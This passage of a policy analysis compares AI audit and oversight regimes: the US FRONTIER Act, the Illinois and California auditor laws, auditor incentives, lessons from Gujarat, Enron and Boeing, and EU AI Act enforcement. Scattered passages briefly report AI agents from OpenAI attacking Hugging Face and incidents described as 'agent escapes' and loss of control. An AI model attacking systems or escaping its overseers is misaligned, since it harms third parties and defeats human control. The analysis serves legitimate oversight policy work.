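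Heavier fines give a company's lawyers more reason to keep its promises vague, which is also a problem with the Illinois audit. The IVO can call a very large developer's framework inadequate if it is vague, but for other developers, only the department's minimum requirements would discourage vagueness.

### Who could stop a release

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, unlike the IVO, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

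The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the order could come first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, during which the company could ask for a hearing where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Courts could not intervene before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

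The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. So the Secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the harm would come years later. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might well agree.

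The bill also limits the president. According to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), emergency orders are the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use another law to take a model off the market for that reason. This protects developers from improvised bans, but it makes the country depend heavily on one cabinet member's willingness to act.

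A court could also stop some releases by enforcing a developer's own framework. Developers must comply with their frameworks, and the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for an injunction to make them do so. If a developer had promised to withhold a model that failed a certain test, a judge could enforce that promise without finding that a catastrophe was imminent, but this kind of case would fail if the developer had made no such promise.

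Amodei's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government intervene earlier, because an agency could block a model after compulsory third-party testing. The FRONTIER Act does not require a test before each release. A developer must publish a report on a new model no later than the day of release, and the IVO's six-monthly report might come months before or after. Under the bill, a model can go on sale unless the Secretary learns of a serious danger in time. The difference matters most for developers that publish their model weights, because no order could recall copies the public had already downloaded.

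Trump's June executive order lets officials examine models before release but gives them no power to block it. A developer can decline to take part, or release the model even if officials are alarmed by what they find. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, early access under the executive order could still give the Secretary evidence for an emergency order.

The three schemes reflect different views on whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Amodei's agency could keep a safe and useful model off the market because of a poor test, which is a real possibility given the state of evaluation science. The FRONTIER Act is more likely to allow the release of a dangerous model, because the Secretary would have to find the danger and act on it over the company's objections. The executive order avoids any risk of blocking safe models by giving up all legal protection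 against dangerous ones.

### Whether states could still require audits

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

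The bill would probably displace a duty that Illinois enacted before the federal law, because it stops states from enforcing such laws as well as from adopting them. An Illinois lawyer might argue that the earlier duty is not "new", but the sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as laws the bill would displace. California's new rules for auditors might partly survive, since they place duties on the auditors and not only on developers.

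Displacing the Illinois law would leave some companies with no audit duty. The retailer in the example above spends too little on AI to need a federal audit, and Illinois could no longer require one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have limited preemption to three years. The July bill sets no time limit on preemption.

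Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. Trahan says that a single standard would protect the public without slowing innovation, and her co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a panel on 1 December that states could adopt conflicting definitions of AI products and that the cost would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

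The argument about small businesses has little bearing on this bill, whose audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI. CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers under several state laws.

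Security is a better reason for a single federal audit, because each separate state audit could give another group of outsiders access to a developer's most sensitive information. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that the company would prefer federal law to require independent technical assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access. MLex (2026), which quotes him, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's auditing laws while pressing Congress for a national baseline. Lehane's statement supports federal assessments in principle but does not endorse the FRONTIER Act, which includes a benefit test and emergency powers.

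Only Illinois requires an audit so far, but other states could soon follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that Virginia and Connecticut had already set up working groups and pilot programmes.

Opponents don't trust Congress to keep a national standard up to date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide federal lawmakers. He added, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That complaint applies to the June draft, and more strongly to the July bill, which would displace state laws indefinitely. But Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks this bill covers.

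In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. A narrow clause reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since companies could still argue over which laws fall into the three areas.

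Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between federal and state duties. EPIC also argues that only Congress can preempt state law and that the administration's attempts to do so by order are unlawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempt, a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been reluctant to preempt these laws itself, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

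On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that moves towards Butler's position. The revised bill would replace the original clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does stay in force, while weaker ones do not. States could still experiment, but companies could again face different rules in different states.

The revision also raises the question of which law is more protective. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal audit, but the July bill gives auditors better access and imposes far larger fines. A court that compared the laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compared them clause by clause. Trahan had not released the revision's full text by the end of November, so it is unclear whether it settles this.

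### The bill after the November elections

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had not advanced by September, and the November elections then changed its prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

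As of December 2026, Trahan might go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Besides the new preemption clause, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would bring the bill closer to what Amodei asked for in November.

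The Democratic majorities are too small to pass such a bill alone. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its officials had already called Fiefia's Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". A federal law that left stronger state laws in force would give the administration less than it wants. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

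## Who chooses, licenses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, a developer picks and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by writing a harsh report. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR is a nonprofit, so the pressure doesn't come only from fees. A developer can also withhold the access that evaluators need to do their work.

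Some evaluators also depend on developers for computing power. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An investigator who needs free credits from a developer can't easily proceed against that developer's wishes, though this isn't evidence that METR held anything back.

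### When candour pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards and can either report it or leave it out. If the auditor cares only about money, it will report the fault when

p × L > V

Here p is the chance that somebody later catches the omission, L is what the auditor would then lose (through fines, lost business or a lost licence), and V is the value of keeping the client, which the auditor gives up by reporting.

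The numbers below are illustrative. The auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, so V is $5 million.

| Situation | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Value of the client | Does candour pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the auditor | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | $5 million | No |
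| Auditor also sells the developer consulting | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | $15 million | No |
| Regulator often repeats the auditor's checks | 30% | $20 million | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a common fund | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | $0 | Yes |

Some remedies reduce the auditor's financial stake in pleasing the developer. A ban on financial ties stops the auditor from selling consulting to the developer or owning its shares. A cooling-off period delays moves between the audit firm and the developer, so that an auditor can't be lenient in the hope of a job offer next month. Random assignment prevents the developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. A common fund, financed by a levy on developers, prevents any developer from withholding a particular auditor's fee.

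Other remedies raise the loss an auditor can expect if it leaves something out. Re-inspection, in which officials or a second firm repeat part of the work, makes it more likely that somebody notices an omission. Registration gives officials a list of auditors and lets them strike off the bad ones. Licensing goes further because officials must approve an auditor before it can work. Liability lets victims sue the auditor, but usually only after the harm has happened.

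The condition applies to auditors that knowingly keep quiet. An auditor that has convinced itself a safeguard is adequate doesn't think there is anything to catch, so a bigger fine won't change its report much. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer works better here, because it removes a reason for the auditor to want to believe the safeguard is adequate.

An auditor who does poor work for a frontier AI developer probably has a low chance of being caught. Accounting fraud often comes to light when the company runs out of cash. But a weak safeguard against biological weapons may go for years without a serious attacker testing it, and until then the auditor who approved it will look competent. Re-inspection therefore matters more here than in fields where failures are frequent and visible.

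### California's register and voluntary tier

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to be audited.

From 1 January 2029, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not testing whether a model can help build a weapon. An auditor who examines a San Francisco developer for Illinois might also have to register in California, because the same controls often serve both states'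 laws, but the Act doesn't settle this.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, its qualifications and the standards it uses. Officials do not test whether it is competent, but the Act requires it to assign people who collectively have the necessary skills. Anyone can report misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, the state body that runs the register. The agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

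AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not audit a system that it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors are barred from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as they finish. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

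AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company it audited a report covering deficiencies, possible remedies and any gaps in the evidence. It doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. A separate law would have to require that, as the Illinois law does.

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to the same agency for designation as an IVO. It must show expertise in assessing AI risks and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether the applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may choose the IVO and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on what it found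 at any developer. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because of SB 813's clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also hurt the developer if the auditor had warned about the fault that caused the harm, because the victim's lawyers would want to show the jury the report.

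LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill, under which private bodies would certify AI systems and a legal presumption could protect the developers of certified models from liability. Developers would have had a strong incentive to choose a lenient certifier. The enacted clause favours developers less, which weakens that incentive but also gives them less reason to pay for an audit.

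### The executive order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which brings some of their deadlines forward. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must open the register by 1 December 2027, about 13 months earlier than the laws required. Registration still becomes compulsory in 2029.

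Newsom also asked the agency to study much stronger measures. One would require every large frontier developer to host IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent reviewers to verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO had judged adequate. The second would have let private organisations decide what counts as safe enough.

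The agency's response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give that decision to the state. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hire their own.

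Assigning auditors to companies would change auditors' incentives more than anything else in these American proposals. The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, rather than to a common fund for audits. The surcharge would discourage voluntary audits but make little difference to compulsory ones.

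As of December 2026, none of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Losing a licence after approving a bad model

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence in certain cases, including when a model that the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards.

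For example, if an IVO approved a developer's biological safeguards and officials later learned that users could get around them with a simple trick, the IVO would lose its licence, even if it had worked carefully and nobody had been hurt. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the safeguards failed because the developer didn't make that fix.

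This rule gives an IVO a strong reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to list every weakness it can imagine, so that it can later show it had flagged the one that mattered. A report with 200 recommendations protects the IVO but doesn't help the developer decide what to fix first. Careful IVOs might also avoid the riskiest developers, who most need a careful assessment.

Losing a licence is also a weaker threat than it seems when an auditor has few clients. If candour would certainly lose the IVO a client, and silence risks only its licence, an IVO with one client does better by staying silent, because it then loses that client only if it is caught. With five equally valuable clients, losing the licence is five times as costly as losing one client, so the IVO does better by being candid only when the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. At a 5 percent chance, it would need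 more than 20 clients, and there are far fewer very large frontier developers than that.

The department might hesitate to use the rule, because revoking a licence could mean admitting that it had approved a bad method. If only two or three IVOs existed, revocation could also leave a developer without an assessor. The Under Secretary could, however, use extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Regular checks would make poor assessments more likely to be caught, but the bill leaves them to the Under Secretary's discretion.

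A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is sensible, since a single catastrophe could produce claims that no auditor or insurer could pay. But immunity this broad would leave the licence rule as almost the only check on IVOs.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

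The best direct evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in India. Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that put 233 of 473 plants under new rules.

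In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants still chose and paid their own auditors.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

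Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by a moderate amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. This matters because a more honest report is of limited use if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, and the plants seem to have expected it to use the better information.

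The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the common fund or the repeat measurements. A state that adopted only the cheapest of these changes shouldn't expect the same result.

Two engineers can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare numbers, but some AI audits are harder to check this way. The Gujarat method therefore suits compliance audits better than adequacy assessments. In a compliance audit, a second auditor could check whether a developer ran a test on the date in its records, or repeat the test on the same version of the model.

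Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and a biosecurity group can't easily replace a cybersecurity firm. A regulator could draw a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. This would fit the FRONTIER Act, which lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment but keeps it responsible for the whole. Even if only three organisations could lead an audit, drawing one at random would be better than letting the developer choose.

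### Accounting after Enron

American law took a different approach after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. Andersen risked losing that income if it upset Enron, as in the second row of the table.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required lead partners to rotate off a client after five years and members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job there. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, instead of the company's managers. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms and inspects samples of their work, every year for the largest firms and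 at least once every three years for most others.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress left this conflict of interest in place and relied largely on inspecting the auditors' work. There is reasonable evidence that inspection helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the differences.

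The study was not randomised, so countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways. The board also reports that 46 percent of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, still lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still high for a profession with long-established standards, which AI auditors don't yet have.

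Inspection also gives auditors a reason to influence the inspectors. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million. A cooling-off period for AI auditors should therefore also cover the officials who supervise them.

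### Boeing's in-house certifiers

In aviation, regulators can delegate certification work to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised Boeing employees check on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet safety rules. Boeing pays these employees, and its managers control their careers. The FAA has used delegates for decades because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything.

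The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down after a signal from a single sensor. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could move the tail surface that controls the nose, but FAA engineers assessing its safety didn't get a full account of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

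The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that some Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them to the agency. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Later in 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it illegal to interfere with the people doing it, but still let the FAA delegate it to manufacturers' employees.

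An IVO is more independent than a Boeing employee, because it has its own managers and may have other clients. Boeing's employees are more like the internal teams that check a developer's monitoring under the White House accord. But a state that licenses IVOs could easily repeat the FAA's other mistake, which was to rely on delegates for knowledge that its own staff lacked. This left the FAA poorly placed to notice what the delegates had left out. The state needs some experts of its own who can read a report and notice that a test is missing.

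### Cost, capture and incumbents

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, even counting security precautions and senior engineers' time, but a stronger one to AB 1405, which covers audits of AI systems of any size. A two-person firm that checks software for small businesses will need the same registration as one that audits OpenAI, and will have to keep its records for ten years. Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the Act's reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, and complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules but favours large accounting firms over specialist AI evaluators, who may understand the models better.

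Capture happens when a supervisor starts to serve the companies it supervises. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will know which standards their employers can easily meet. There are few specialists, and they move between employers. Ziosi and others note that, among the people who worked on their Carnegie report about California's frontier AI law, one author is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but legislators writing a strict cooling-off rule would have to allow for the small number of specialists.

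Placing IVOs on site improves access but could make capture worse. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but the supervisors' record is mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the finance professor David Beim review its supervision, and he found that examiners were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the developer works.

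State assignment protects the auditor from the developer but gives officials more power. A governor who disliked a company could send it the harshest auditor, or send a friendly company the mildest. A random draw from a published list would limit this, and a fixed formula for the fund would make it harder for officials to withhold money from an unpopular auditor.

Licensing can also protect established auditors from competition. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have received better audits afterwards. But frontier AI has far fewer auditors with the necessary skills than accounting had, and strict entry rules could leave developers with a choice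 of two or three.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs and any barriers to entry. Congress could use these reports to adjust the licensing rules before a shortage of auditors became an excuse to suspend audits.

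## Requirements in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The US laws and bills leave most of the examining to private auditors. In the European Union, the regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acting through its AI Office. The Commission can examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer does not choose them.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

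The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest requirements for these companies apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US laws. The European Commission can also designate other models.

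Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

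The developer must also tell the AI Office when a model meets the criteria, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks to address.

None of these duties requires developers to use outside evaluators. The Act's preamble treats internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Her statement goes further than Article 55, as the explicit obligation is in a code of practice that developers sign voluntarily.

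### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show this in some other way, and the Commission decides whether that is good enough.

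Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access that developers should give evaluators, which can include the model's internal activations, its written chains of reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. An evaluator with that version can learn what the model can do, as well as how often its filters block requests.

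One of the code's two exceptions lets a developer skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exception should rarely cover the most capable new model, because no model already shown to be safe performs as well. It is more useful to companies slightly behind the leaders. The exception is weak because two models with similar scores can behave differently when they act as agents over many hours.

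The other exception applies if the developer makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and fails. The code needs some such exception because specialists are scarce. But a developer could cause its own search to fail by offering little time or restrictive terms, so the AI Office would have to check why evaluators declined the work. The code also requires a developer without an external evaluation to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

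The developer sends the AI Office a report on each new model, with any available reports from the external evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. The AI Office therefore learns about the external evaluations without having to ask, an advantage over the White House accord. The public may see only a summary.

The code does not specify what makes an evaluator independent enough. In June 2026 the AI Office was still gathering advice on this question, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop planned for July. For now, a developer selects its own evaluators and must justify the choice.

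*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the evaluator rule. Meta has not signed, so it must still meet Article 55 but has not promised to allow outside evaluators.

### The Commission's own examinations

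Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has requested are not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states (European Commission, *Article 92*).

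The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of them can issue an alert, which gives people outside the Commission a formal way to press it to act. A third of them can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

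The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the examiners run. This is more access than METR has at Anthropic under their voluntary arrangement, and far more than the Illinois law guarantees to an auditor.

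The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It picks them through an open call, a standing list, a public tender or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert and give reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

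Few people would pass a strict version of this test, because most organisations with experience of evaluating frontier models gained it by working with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The regulation requires the Commission to consider contracts with developers but doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have them, so the Commission has some room to choose between an expert with ties to developers and one without experience.

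The Illinois example, in which a developer faithfully followed a lax threshold for biological risk, would end differently in the EU. The AI Office could start by requesting the test results and the reasons for the threshold. If the answers were inadequate, it could demand access to the model and have its own experts repeat the test with the safeguards removed. If their results raised serious concerns, the Commission could require better safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even though the developer had followed its own framework.

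Before it opens a formal case, the Commission can also issue an interim order to keep a model off the EU market if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to its model. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than under the Illinois law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

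The main weakness of this system is that it sets no schedule for examining models. Illinois requires an audit every year even if nobody suspects a problem. The Commission can examine a model more deeply, but it can also go years without examining one. In an open letter, the nonprofit Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

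The AI Office has limited capacity. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The office planned to add 38 people as enforcement began, and it may interview developers' employees during investigations, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports. It is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the office will depend heavily on outside experts or the developers' own systems.

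### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

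Accounts differ on the date and legal force of these requests. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents developers before the AI Office. Mätzler adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request. Mondaq nonetheless calls the requests legally binding, and the Act supports this reading for general-purpose models because it allows fines for failing to comply with a request as well as for giving a misleading answer.

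On 11 September, after reporters asked about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

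On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, this time about particular incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a penalty for hiding incidents would not be enough, and someone independent would have to check the logs.

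The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission had therefore announced no evaluation under Article 92, no formal case and no fine under these powers.

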